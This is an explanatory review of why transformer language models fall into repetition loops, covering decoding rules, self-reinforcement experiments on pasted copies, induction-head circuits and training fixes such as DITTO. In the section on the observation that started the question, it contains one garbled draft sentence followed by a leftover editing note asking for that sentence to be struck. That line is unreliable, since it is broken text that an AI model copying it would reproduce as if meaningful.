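# Self-reinforcing repetition in transformer language models and the mechanisms behind it

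## What is a repetition loop, and how does a transformer produce text?

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues, and it can write by adding its predictions to the text one after another. Sometimes it falls into a repetition loop, where it keeps producing the same sentence and never moves on. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) give a typical example in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a model with 750 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words, and gave it a passage about the rim of a crater to continue. The model added a sentence about the crater's age, then wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and repeated that sentence until the end of the printed excerpt.

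*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces reports of such loops back to 2018. To see why the loops are hard to explain, readers need to know roughly what happens inside the model each time it adds a word.

### Choosing the next token

The unit of text that a model reads and predicts is the token, a word or part of a word. The crater model has whole words and punctuation marks as its tokens, which makes it easy to follow. Given any sequence of tokens, a model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, an estimate of how likely each one is to come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these single steps:

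P(x₁ … xₘ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × P(x₃ | x₁ x₂) × … × P(xₘ | x₁ … xₘ₋₁)

The upright bar means "given". Training adjusts the parameters to maximize the probability of the texts in the training corpus. The model produces text by autoregressive generation, in which a program runs the model to predict the next token, uses a rule to pick a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

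A rule outside the network picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same text always leads to the same continuation. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) introduced top-p sampling under the name "nucleus sampling". This method draws at random from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. As an invented example, suppose that after "The South Crater is" a model gives "located" a probability of 0.50, "a" 0.20 and "named" 0.15, and spreads the rest thinly over other tokens. With p = 0.8, the set contains all three of these tokens, because the first two add up to only 0.70 and the third brings the sum to 0.85. Top-p sampling then picks "located" about 59% of the time (0.50/0.85). If "located" had a probability of 0.8 or more, it would be the only token in the set, and top-p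 sampling would always pick it, as greedy decoding does.

The choice of rule strongly affects how often a model falls into repetition. Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model about as big as the crater model, generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens under each of several rules. Under greedy decoding, 73.66% of the passages ended in repetition. Under top-p sampling with p = 0.95, the rate was 0.36%, close to the 0.28% they found in human text. Greedy decoding is only part of the cause, because it can pick a repeated token only if the model has already ranked that token first.

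### One token's way through a layer

A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, produces the ranking. The crater model has 16 layers, each with 8 attention heads and 4,096 neurons. At the word "is" in the second copy of the crater sentence, for example, the model is about to predict "located".

The model starts from a stored vector for "is", a list of 1,024 numbers. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the one running vector at that position. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

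In each layer the attention heads come first. A head uses learned matrices to turn the stream vector at each position into three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the computation in full. The head compares the query of the current position i with the key of every position j up to and including i:

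score(i, j) = query(i) · key(j) / √d

Here the dot means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results, and d is the length of the vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights that are all positive and sum to one:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so a moderate lead in score becomes a large lead in weight. The head multiplies the value from each position by that position's weight and adds up the results. It then uses another matrix to convert the sum back to 1,024 numbers, which it adds to the stream at "is". The information added therefore comes from the values, and the queries and keys determine how much each position contributes.

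Attention is the only step that passes information from one position to another. The parameters stay fixed while the model writes, so the only thing that changes between the second copy of the crater sentence and the tenth is the amount of preceding text. Any effect of the earlier copies on the prediction must therefore pass through attention heads at some point. The obvious candidates are induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

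After attention, the feed-forward part of the layer processes each position separately. Each of its neurons multiplies the stream vector entry by entry with its own input weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function (in many models, one that turns negative numbers into about zero). The resulting number is the neuron's activation. Each neuron also has an output vector, which the layer scales by the activation and adds to the stream. Ferrando and colleagues compare the input weights to pattern detectors: a neuron adds a lot of its output vector when its pattern is present, and little or nothing otherwise.

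The remaining layers do the same with their own parameters. After the last layer, a matrix converts the stream vector at "is" into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Many programs divide the logits by a number called the temperature before this softmax. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely, and as it approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

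Heads and neurons all add to the stream, so researchers can split the logit of "located" into contributions from each head, each neuron and the starting vector. A head that adds 2 to that logit multiplies the ratio between the probability of "located" and that of any other token by e², about 7.4. Researchers can use the split to look for the few parts, among the crater model's 128 heads and 65,536 neurons, that raise the logit of a repeated token. The split is not quite exact, because the model rescales the stream vector just before the final matrix and the sum only works if one treats the scaling factor as a constant. This rescaling, called layer normalisation, appears in the readout formula of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026). The split also covers only direct contributions. A head in layer 3 may add nothing to the logit of "located" and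 still matter a great deal, because a head in layer 10 depends on its output. Researchers look for such indirect effects by ablation, in which they switch a component off, often by setting its output to zero, and see how the prediction changes.

### When a text counts as a loop

Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, give a formal definition. Write w(t) for the token at position t. The text is in a loop with cycle length n if there is a position T such that

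w(t + n) = w(t) for every t ≥ T

The text before T can be anything. The n tokens starting at T form one cycle, and every later token equals the token n places before it. The crater sentence has 13 words and a full stop, so n is 14, and T can be the position of the "The" that opens the first copy. (The equation also holds for multiples of 14, but the cycle length is the smallest n that works.) After its opening word, the sentence contains "the" twice, once before "southern" and once before "northern", so a model has to take into account more than the last token to stay in this loop.

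Real outputs are finite, so in practice researchers use cruder tests. Holtzman and colleagues counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens occurring at least three times in a row. Pipis and colleagues, who work with much longer outputs, require some run of 30 tokens to appear at least 20 times. A text can pass the first test and fall far short of the second, so loop rates from different papers are seldom comparable. The formal definition also excludes some text that any reader would call a loop. For example, Xu and colleagues report that their models often insert a stray token between two copies or change the sentence slightly from one copy to the next.

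### The observation that started the question

Holtzman and colleagues showed that a language model assigns a phrase a higher probability each time the phrase is repeated. They called this a positive feedback loop and found it for the vast majority of the phrases they tried, long or short, including phrases of randomly sampled tokens. A string of unrelated words is not normally a good continuation of a text, so its rising probability must come from the fact that the phrase has already occurred.

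This evidence was weak because it consisted of a graph and a one-sentence summary, with no statistics across phrases. Xu and colleagues made the same criticism, then measured the effect and called it self-reinforcement. They also checked the crater text, where the probability of "located" rose with almost every copy.

The effect is puzzling because people hardly ever write like this. Xu and colleagues split Wikitext-103 into sentences at full stops, question marks and exclamation marks, and found that only 0.02% of sentences were identical to the one just before. One would expect a model trained on such text to give an immediate repeat almost no probability.

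Human text is not the text a model finds most probable. Holtzman and colleagues found that it repeatedly moves to less likely, more informative words, while the output of probability-maximising methods stays probable throughout. They conjectured that this is because people avoid stating the obvious (citing the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation), which a model that predicts one word at a time will have trouble capturing. They thought it unlikely that larger models alone would solve the problem, a forecast that has proved only partly right. Pipis and colleagues write that looping became less severe as models grew and the data for training them to follow instructions improved, but that it returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 700 tasks built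 to provoke loops. Even Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two leading commercial models of 2025, looped on roughly 5 to 7% of these tasks, though neither looped at all on two ordinary hard benchmarks.

I think is not needed to grant the puzzle its full size, however.

(Editing note: strike the one-line paragraph above, a garbled draft sentence, together with this note.)

The 0.02% figure makes the puzzle look somewhat bigger than it is, because it is the share of all sentences that repeat the previous one. Among texts that already have ten identical sentences in a row, the share that continue to an eleventh may well be high, since such texts are presumably refrains, templates or damaged pages. After ten copies, one more could be a sound prediction. The first repeat or two, in the middle of plain prose about a crater, are harder to justify. Some copying is useful even there, as Xu and colleagues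 point out, because names and set phrases recur throughout a long article and a good model must be able to repeat them.

### Starting and persisting

How a loop starts is therefore a different question from why it persists. The crater loop started just after the first copy's full stop, when the model again ranked "The", then "South", then "Crater" first. The single copy in the context could already have raised the probability of a repeat, but something still had to make the opening words the most likely ones again. The question of persistence is why, later in the loop, ten copies lead to an eleventh.

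Pipis and colleagues treat the growing probability as a catalyst that strengthens a loop, whatever started it. Duan and colleagues make a similar distinction for reasoning models, between the impasse in the reasoning that triggers a loop and the attention pattern that sustains it. What sustains a loop may be less well understood than what starts it. According to *LoopGuard* (2026), a paper on breaking loops during generation, work on deliberately provoking loops has shown that they are stable and reproducible but hasn't explained what sustains them. Persistence is easier to set up in an experiment, though. Xu and colleagues pasted the copies into the context by hand, which shows how a given number of copies affects the probability of the next, but not how a model comes to write the second copy on its own.

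## How much does each repetition raise the probability of the next?

In the crater text, the probability of "located" rose with almost every copy of its sentence, but one word in one passage cannot show how large the effect usually is or whether it extends to sentences the model would never have written. Xu and colleagues therefore fed the model a sentence followed by 100 further copies of it and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. In their toy example, "I love oranges", they compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love".

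They ran the crater model on 3,000 sentences in this way. A thousand came from Wikipedia articles in the Wikitext-103 development set, and a thousand came from the book collection BookCorpus. The other thousand were random strings of tokens from the vocabulary, one of which begins "fría backed rounds Manganiello Benzedrine".

### Repeating a sentence a hundred times

Write p(n, l) for the probability of the sentence's l-th token when n complete copies, and then the sentence's first l − 1 tokens, precede it. In the first copy n is 0, so the model has no earlier copy to draw on. For a sentence of L tokens, the three measures are

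TP(n) = (1/L) × Σₗ p(n, l)

IP(n) = (1/L) × the number of tokens l with p(n, l) > p(0, l)

WR(n) = (1/L) × the number of tokens l with p(n, l) > p(0, l) that are also the model's top choice

TP is the average token probability. IP is the share of tokens that are more probable than in the first copy. WR, the "winner rate", is the share that are more probable and that greedy decoding would also pick. Xu and colleagues averaged each measure over the 1,000 sentences of a corpus.

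An invented example shows how the measures differ. Suppose the tokens "I", "love", "oranges" and the full stop have probabilities of 0.02, 0.10, 0.01 and 0.30 in the first copy, and 0.05, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.25 in the second, where "love" and "oranges" become top choices. TP triples, from about 0.11 to about 0.33. IP(1) is 0.75, because only the full stop became less probable, and WR(1) is 0.5.

In the experiment, a single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90% of tokens in all three corpora. As copies accumulated, the three measures rose almost without interruption and then levelled off at a ceiling. (How close the ceiling comes to 1 matters a great deal for whether a model can still leave a loop.)

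The 90% figure may partly reflect longer context rather than repetition. A token in the first copy has only the start of its own sentence before it, while in the second copy it has a whole extra sentence, and more text often makes prediction easier whatever the text is about. Xu and colleagues did not report a control that put a different sentence first, which would have separated the two effects. The random strings make this less of a concern, because they also passed 90% and unrelated text hardly helps predict a randomly chosen token. The rise over the first few copies is more trustworthy than the exact level at which the curves flatten, because the model trained on samples of at most 1,536 tokens, and 101 copies of a 16-token sentence exceed that.

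Probability rose faster with repetition for sentences that were likely to begin with. Sentences from Wikipedia and books approached their ceiling after a few copies, faster than random strings did. When Xu and colleagues sorted the Wikipedia sentences into five equal groups by initial TP, the groups that started higher also reached higher TP and WR. This would help explain why greedy decoding loops so often, because it tends to write sentences with high initial probability, and their probability rises fastest.

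Whether the effect is "stronger" for likely sentences depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose repetition raises the probability of a random token from 0.00001 to 0.5 and that of a Wikipedia token from 0.3 to 0.95. The Wikipedia token ends higher and is more likely to loop, but its odds have grown only about 44-fold, while those of the random token have grown 100,000-fold. On the logit scale, where heads and neurons add their contributions, the random token has moved by about 11.5 and the Wikipedia token by 3.8. The finding is therefore a good guide to which sentences will loop, but a poor measure of how much the earlier copies raise a token's logit.

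### Loops that the model wrote itself

Results from a model reading 100 pasted copies may not carry over to loops that arise in ordinary generation. Xu and colleagues' only evidence from generated text is the curve for "located". They gave three reasons for pasting the copies. A model does not always fall into a loop, so natural examples are patchy. When it does, stray tokens and small changes between copies make it impossible to match every token with its counterpart. Their main reason was to learn whether the effect belongs to language modelling in general, which required sentences of every kind, including ungrammatical ones.

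Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) had already published better evidence of this kind in *Improving Diversity of Neural Text Generation via Inverse Probability Weighting*. They prompted GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters) with the opening of a Byron poem, "She walks in beauty", and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 1,024 tokens using top-p sampling with p = 0.95. To find loops, they looked for stretches of 200 tokens with a very narrow vocabulary. They then lined up the successive appearances of each word that occurred more than 30 times in such a stretch.

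After a few appearances, the probability of the repeated word approached 1. The word also became the model's top choice, and the entropy of the prediction (a measure of how widely the probability is spread over different tokens) fell towards 0. Zhang and colleagues printed the word-by-word predictions for one continuation in which the model repeated the sentence "She walks in beauty". In the first cycle, there were many plausible alternatives to "She" and "walks" but few to "in" and "beauty". By the third cycle, "in" and "beauty" had almost all the probability at their positions, and the predictions for "She" and "walks" had also narrowed.

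The rise also occurs when a model samples its own text, with no copies pasted in. But the curves from Zhang and colleagues exaggerate how reliable it is, because they include only continuations that ended up in a loop. A phrase that the model repeated three times, with rising probability, before moving on to something else would not appear in them. The curves therefore don't show how often a model starts repeating itself and then stops.

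### Larger models and incomplete copies

The crater model and GPT-2 Small are small by later standards. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment on larger models from Meta, using seven sizes of OPT (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and four of LLaMA (7 to 65 billion). As the team repeated the sentence "Answer is A", the 7-billion LLaMA's probability for "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1.0. The team also tested 1,000 sentences each from Wikitext-103 and BookCorpus, and 1,000 made of random words. After ten copies, the average probability had risen markedly in all eleven models.

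In these models, the probability of even random strings rose from near zero to near 1, whereas Xu and colleagues reported a weaker effect for such strings. Yan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the size of the models and their training corpora, although they list Xu's model at 150 million parameters and the original paper gives 750 million. Model size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the smallest OPT model has fewer parameters than Xu's and also showed a strong effect. The training data differ far more, from about a hundred million words of Wikipedia for Xu's model to trillions of tokens for the largest models.

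Yan and colleagues also tested how much of a sentence has to recur by keeping some tokens of a random sentence fixed and replacing the others with new random tokens in every copy, as in "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red". They repeated each pattern 20 times in the four LLaMA models. Even a single fixed token became more probable. When two fixed tokens were adjacent, the probability of the second after the first rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several copies. When other tokens separated them, it rose only to about 0.2, and the number of tokens in between made little difference. The effect was stronger with more fixed tokens. It was also stronger in larger models, especially when the fixed tokens were separated.

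An exact copy is therefore the extreme case of a more general effect, in which tokens that have occurred together raise each other's probability. Few-shot prompts, which give a model worked examples before a question, produce the same effect. Yan and colleagues used five multiple-choice examples and moved the correct option so that every answer was D. The repeated "Answer: D" pulled the model towards D whether or not D was correct. Compared with ordinary examples, accuracy rose from 60% to 77% on new questions whose answer was D, and fell from 64% to 58% on those whose answer was A, B or C.

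To explain the effect, they counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The more often a word had already appeared in a stretch of 1,024 tokens, the more likely it was to appear again. They conclude that training a model to predict such text inevitably produces reinforcement. The count makes it plausible that some reinforcement is just good prediction. But it covers only single words, and Wikipedia almost never repeats a whole sentence straight away. The idea that models generalise from recurring words to recurring sentences is therefore still an untested conjecture.

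### Pruned models and speech models

Measurements from 2026 extend the result to other kinds of model, but their designs provide weaker evidence. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, studied pruning, which removes parts of a trained network to reduce the computation it needs. They repeated one sentence after a fixed opening, "The cemetery is designed to be a peaceful place", and found that the probabilities of its tokens quickly levelled off at a high value. They call this a qualitative diagnostic, which is fair for a test with a single sentence. They also warn that the average probability does not directly estimate the chance of staying in a loop.

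The same paper has firmer numbers on how often loops occur. Under greedy decoding, an unpruned Llama model produced repetitive text in 26.6% of cases, and two pruned versions did so in about 63%. Pruning may not account for the whole difference, because the pruned models were also trained further on a set of instructions and answers. The one-sentence test cannot show whether pruning makes each repetition raise the probability of the next by more.

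An experiment on speech models controlled the number of repetitions more closely. In *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations*, Kim, Godiva and colleagues (2026) tested Moshi and PersonaPlex, two models that listen and speak at the same time. They took 20 recorded conversations per model and stopped each at least 30 seconds before the model would have begun to repeat itself. They then made the model say "purple", a word absent from the previous two minutes, between 0 and 32 times. Finally, they let it generate speech freely for 20 seconds, with three random seeds, and counted how often it said "purple" during that time.

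Without the forced words, neither model said "purple". In PersonaPlex, its share of the spoken words rose steeply up to four insertions, then more slowly, reaching 28.4% at 32. In Moshi, it stayed below 10% however many times the word was inserted. Because the experiment changes the number of repetitions but not the preceding conversation, it is good evidence that recent repetition causes more repetition. However, a share of spoken words is a different quantity from a token probability, and the 28.4% includes the effects of the model's own output, since every "purple" it adds during the 20 seconds joins the context and can lead to another. Kim and colleagues also chose conversations in which the model was about to start repeating itself anyway, and other conversations might have given smaller numbers.

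Another result from the same paper suggests that self-reinforcement only partly explains why these models repeat themselves. Both models normally discard the oldest part of the conversation to make room for new input. When Kim and colleagues made Moshi always keep the first entry in its memory, the share of hour-long runs without repetition rose from 35% to 90%, with no penalty on repeated words. The model's recent words could still reinforce themselves as much as before. Losing the first entry had somehow made the model far more prone to repeat, an effect that a curve of probability against number of copies would not show.

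### Where extra copies lower the probability

All the tests so far measure the probability of continuing repeated text. Wang (2026), in *When More Becomes Less*, compared this with the probability of using the repeated word in a new clause. The prompt begins with a noun repeated up to 30 times. Wang measured the noun's probability either directly after the last copy or after a full stop and the start of a new clause, such as "The word I keep thinking about is".

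Measured directly after the copies, the noun's probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off by about 20, much as in the earlier experiments. Measured after the new clause, it usually rose at first and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, the average probability fell from 0.223 after 3 copies to 0.065 after 30. Wang tested the new clause on 13 open models, including two that fill in a blank instead of predicting the next token, and reports a drop in all 13.

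That count sounds stronger than it is. For each noun, Wang computed the drop as

drop = (highest probability − probability at 30 copies) / highest probability

and searched for the highest probability among several numbers of copies, including 30. A noun that was most probable at 30 copies has a drop of 0, and any other noun has a positive drop. No noun can have a negative one, so a little noise is enough to make the average positive. More convincing is that in 12 of the 13 models the curve averaged over all the nouns turned downwards before 30 copies. In several of them the fall was large.

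The repeated noun was still far more probable than it would have been without any copies. In four of the models, its probability was 0.042 to 0.260 after 30 copies, but below 0.001 when Wang replaced the copies with random words, with 30 copies of "table", or with nothing. A few copies make the word much easier to retrieve in a new clause, and further copies reverse part of that increase. When Wang also stated the answer at the start of the prompt, the drops from further copies shrank by 75 to 86%, so the loss may be modest in a more natural prompt. The nouns were all single tokens, and Wang took the measurement directly after the copies in only three models.

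This limits the general claim about self-reinforcement without contradicting it. When a model is in a loop, the earlier copies always supply an example of what comes next. The new clause doesn't appear earlier in the prompt, so the model has no example of what follows it. More copies steadily raise the probability of continuing the repeated text, but they don't keep raising the probability of its words in every other context.

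### What the curves leave out

In the pasted-copy experiments, the model never has to produce a copy itself. The probability of "oranges" in the second copy is its probability given that "I love" is already there. To write the whole sentence again, the model has to get every token right in turn, and the probability of that is a product:

P(whole copy) = p(n, 1) × p(n, 2) × … × p(n, L)

With the invented numbers from earlier, the second copy of "I love oranges" has a TP of 0.33, but the probability of the whole copy is 0.05 × 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.003. For a 14-token sentence like the crater sentence, a probability of 0.9 at every token gives a 23% chance of a complete copy under plain sampling, and 0.99 gives 87%. A small increase in token probability near 1 can therefore raise the chance of a complete copy more than a large increase at lower values.

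An average can also hide a single weak point in the loop, most likely at the beginning of the sentence. In the Byron loop, the model's predictions were least certain at "She" and "walks". Lee and colleagues found evidence that the opening matters. They took the passages generated by their unpruned model, found where each loop began, and replaced the first two tokens with other highly probable ones. When the model continued from there, the share of repetitive passages fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding. Experiments with pasted copies supply those opening tokens, so the model doesn't have to generate them.

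A rising curve also does not determine how often a model loops. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of training repetition out of the crater model. With ordinary training, 14.5% of the sentences in its greedy output were duplicates. ScaleGrad, an earlier method that pushes the model towards tokens it has not yet used, cut this to 5.2%. This made the model less likely to get into a loop but did not remove the self-reinforcement. When the researchers pasted in copies by hand, the ScaleGrad model's curves still rose almost without a break.

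Their own method, DITTO, goes for the curve itself. It gives the model artificial passages made of one repeated sentence and adds a penalty for every token from the second copy onwards:

penalty = −log(1 − |p(n, l) − λ × p(n − 1, l)|)

The penalty is zero when each copy's token is λ times as probable as the same token in the copy before, so λ = 0.5 trains the model to halve the probability with every copy. After 10,000 steps split equally between this and normal training, the curves fell steeply as copies accumulated, and duplicates dropped to 2.9% of sentences. The model's predictions of ordinary Wikipedia text also improved slightly. This is some evidence against the view that reinforcement is an inevitable result of learning to predict text, at least for whole sentences. However, when the artificial passages were at most 150 tokens long, the curves began to climb again on longer inputs.

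None of these results identifies a mechanism. Xu and colleagues suspect that the model has learned a shortcut for copying but acknowledge that they did not examine the architecture, and Yan and colleagues treat the model as a whole. Similar curves could have different causes, so Mahaut and Franzon compare the probability curves of loops with different origins. Wang measured how much attention four models gave to the repeated noun from the end of the new clause. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the copies together received about 11% of the attention when there were 3 of them and 47% when there were 30. The noun's probability fell over the same range, so more attention to the copies does not by itself make a model repeat them, and the effect depends on what the attention heads do with the text they attend to.

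## How do attention heads copy earlier text?

To continue a loop, a model has to find the earlier position that corresponds to the current one and reproduce the token that came after it. Induction heads do this. Elhage and colleagues discovered them in 2021 in small transformers with attention layers but no feed-forward layers. An induction head depends on a second attention head in an earlier layer.

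### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains "A B … A" and the model is about to predict the next token. In the crater text, A could be "South" and B "Crater". A head that attends to tokens resembling the current one would attend from the second "South" to the first and copy "South", which is the wrong word. It should instead attend to "Crater", the token after the first "South". "Crater" is the right token only because it follows "South", but at first the stream vector at "Crater" has no information about the preceding token.

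Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, describe how two heads in successive layers solve this problem:

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Crater", it adds a transformed copy of "South" to the stream. The vector there now contains both the token itself and the token that preceded it.
2. In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "South" and a key from every position so far. Its key matrix reads the part of the stream that the previous-token head wrote, so the query for "South" matches the key at "Crater".
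3. The induction head therefore gives "Crater" a large attention weight. The value it takes from there represents "Crater" itself, not the token before it.
4. The head's output matrix converts this value into a vector that raises the logit of "Crater".

The copy in step 1 must be transformed, because otherwise the model could not distinguish "the token here is South" from "the token before this one was South".

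The procedure is the same whatever A and B are, so it works on sequences that never occurred in training. This would explain why repetition raises the probability of even random strings.

Some models reach the same result in a different way. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each token's position to the stream. A head in an earlier layer attends from the second "South" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there.

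In the crater loop, a head that matches only "the" would raise the logits of both "southern" and "northern". Olsson and colleagues often found induction heads that match several preceding tokens, which can distinguish the "the" before "southern" from the one before "northern".

### Finding induction heads in trained models

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour, because they could not trace the full circuit through the weights of large models. They give the model the same sequence of random tokens twice in a row. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). They use random tokens because in ordinary text a head could pass these tests by attending to any earlier word that would fit the sentence.

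The prefix-matching score is the average share of a head's attention that goes to the expected token. In a model with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers, one head in layer 21 scored 0.75 on this test and 0.89 on copying. Some heads that pass the test also match more loosely. When a sentence appears in English, French and German, a head in layer 7 of the same model attends to the word whose translation comes next. If other heads tolerate small differences in the same way, they could keep a loop going when the copies are not quite identical, as Xu and colleagues observed in their generated text.

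Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, induction heads appear abruptly in models with more than one layer. During the same period, the models become much better at using earlier text. Olsson and colleagues measured this by comparing the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token) at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4.

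After this period, the models were better at completing "Dursleys" in the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a name that had already occurred in the text. They were worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Copying improves prediction on average, but it also produces errors of the kind that could start a repetition.

The fact that both changes happen together does not show that one causes the other, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They changed the architecture so that the key at each position j mixes in the key from the position before:

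new key(j) = a × key(j) + (1 − a) × key(j − 1)

The model learns a value of a between 0 and 1 for each head. This change lets a single layer perform the functions of both heads. With it, one-layer models, which normally form no induction heads and improve little with context, showed the sharp improvement. Two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

They also ablated heads one at a time in models with one to six layers. In the models without feed-forward layers, induction heads provided almost all of the benefit from earlier text. They did not ablate heads in their larger models, which had 13 million to 13 billion parameters, and call the evidence there correlational. These experiments measure how well models predict ordinary text, so even the strongest results are only indirect evidence about repetition loops.

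In a replication published with the paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported tests of the circuit in two-layer models. His group replaced the heads' attention scores with idealised ones. Exact attention to the previous token reproduced 99% of the previous-token head's effect on the loss. For the induction head, attending only to the first token of the text and to exact matches of the current token reproduced about 65%. Adding matches of two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%. Exact matching therefore leaves about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained, even in a two-layer model.

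The training text also affects how well such heads develop. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) studied this effect by training models on partly repeated data.

### Why more copies could strengthen copying

The circuit explains how one earlier copy can raise the probability of the next. Why ten copies should have a larger effect than one is less obvious, since a single match already identifies the token to copy. One possible reason is that softmax divides a fixed amount of attention among all positions, so each new copy increases the total share that goes to matching positions.

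As an invented illustration, suppose a cycle of 10 tokens begins after 200 other tokens. An induction head gives each matching position a score 4 higher than every other position, so each match has e⁴ ≈ 54.6 times the weight of an ordinary token. After n complete copies there are n matches and 200 + 9n other tokens. Leaving out the current token itself, the share of attention on the matches is

share(n) = 54.6n / (54.6n + 200 + 9n)

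This share is about 0.21 after one copy, 0.53 after five and 0.74 after 20. As n grows, the 200 original tokens matter less, and the share approaches 54.6/63.6, or about 0.86. It can't reach 1 because every cycle also adds nine positions that do not match.

Suppose this head would add 5 to the correct token's logit if all its attention were on the matches. It then adds 1.0 after one copy, 2.6 after 5 and 3.7 after 20. A token with an initial probability of 0.03 rises to 0.08, 0.30 and 0.56 at those points, with a ceiling of 0.69. The curve rises fast and then levels off, roughly as the measured ones do.

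However, the rise in this example depends entirely on the 200 other tokens. Without them, the share is 0.86 after the first copy and stays there. Xu and colleagues put nothing before their pasted sentences, and the probabilities still rose over several copies, so competition with unrelated text cannot explain their result.

Competition with the first token might have a similar effect to competition with text before the copies. Scherlis's approximation of an induction head included attention to the first token of the text, and many heads in large models give that token far more attention than its content warrants. If the first token's attention score is 5.3 higher than an ordinary token's, it has the same weight as 200 ordinary tokens (e⁵·³ ≈ 200). The attention shares are then almost the same as in the example, even with no text before the copies.

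The example also assumes that every match has the same score, which need not be true in real heads. A head that compares several preceding tokens may match better when those tokens are themselves part of an earlier copy. If the lead grew from 4 to 6, the share after five copies would be 0.89 instead of 0.53. Distance could have the opposite effect and lower the scores of the oldest copies. Another assumption is that the same token follows every match, which is false for "the" in the crater sentence if the head matches only one token. The example also covers only one head, while a real model has many, and later layers can strengthen or cancel their output.

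Whether copying wins also depends on what the model would otherwise predict. Wang and Sato analyse a two-layer model in which a feed-forward layer stores how often each token follows each other token in the training data. In simplified form, the logit of B after A is a sum:

logit(B) = copying term + log P(B | A)

Here P(B | A) is the stored probability. Suppose the strongest rival to B has a stored probability of 0.5 and gets no boost from copying. If B's stored probability is 0.3, the copying term has to exceed only 0.5 for B to become the top choice. If B's stored probability is 0.001, the term has to exceed 6.2. The head in the example adds at most 4.3, so it would make B the top choice after one copy in the first case but never in the second. This is one possible explanation for why likely sentences reached their ceiling sooner in the experiments of Xu and colleagues. But this is a toy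 model, and in the LLaMA models that Yan and colleagues tested, even random strings came close to a probability of 1, so the combined copying effect there must be much stronger.

### The claim that induction heads take over

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, make the most direct claim that these heads cause loops. By "toxicity" they mean that induction heads dominate the logits during repetition and crowd out the other heads. They add up the logit contributions of all induction heads into one vector and those of all other heads into another, then compare the lengths of the two vectors:

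toxicity ratio = ‖induction heads‖ / (‖induction heads‖ + ‖other heads‖)

They treat a ratio of 0.65 or more as toxic and one below 0.5 as normal. They tracked the ratio over 512 generated tokens in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on a task that calls for 512 repetitions. The ratio rose sharply on this task and stayed fairly low on two ordinary question-answering benchmarks. The entropy of the predictions also fell faster under toxic conditions, with a decay rate of 1.7 compared with 0.3.

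The ratio is a questionable measure of dominance because the length of a logit vector depends on all the tokens in the vocabulary, not just the repeated one. A head that added 3 to every logit would produce a very long vector without changing any probability. The ratio also leaves out the feed-forward neurons, which affect the logits too. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) examines neurons and induction heads together.

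The theoretical argument has a similar gap, because Wang and colleagues derive the fall in entropy by assuming that the token the induction heads promote already has a probability close to 1. Any process that concentrated probability on one token would lower the entropy in the same way. A model that correctly follows an instruction to repeat something should also have a high ratio, so the ratio's rise in this task does not show that induction heads cause unwanted loops.

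Better evidence comes from an intervention called descaling, which divides the output of every induction head by log(t + 2) at generation step t and leaves the other heads alone. This leaves about 40% of each induction head's output at step 10 and about 16% at step 512. The induction heads were identified beforehand using synthetic copying tasks.

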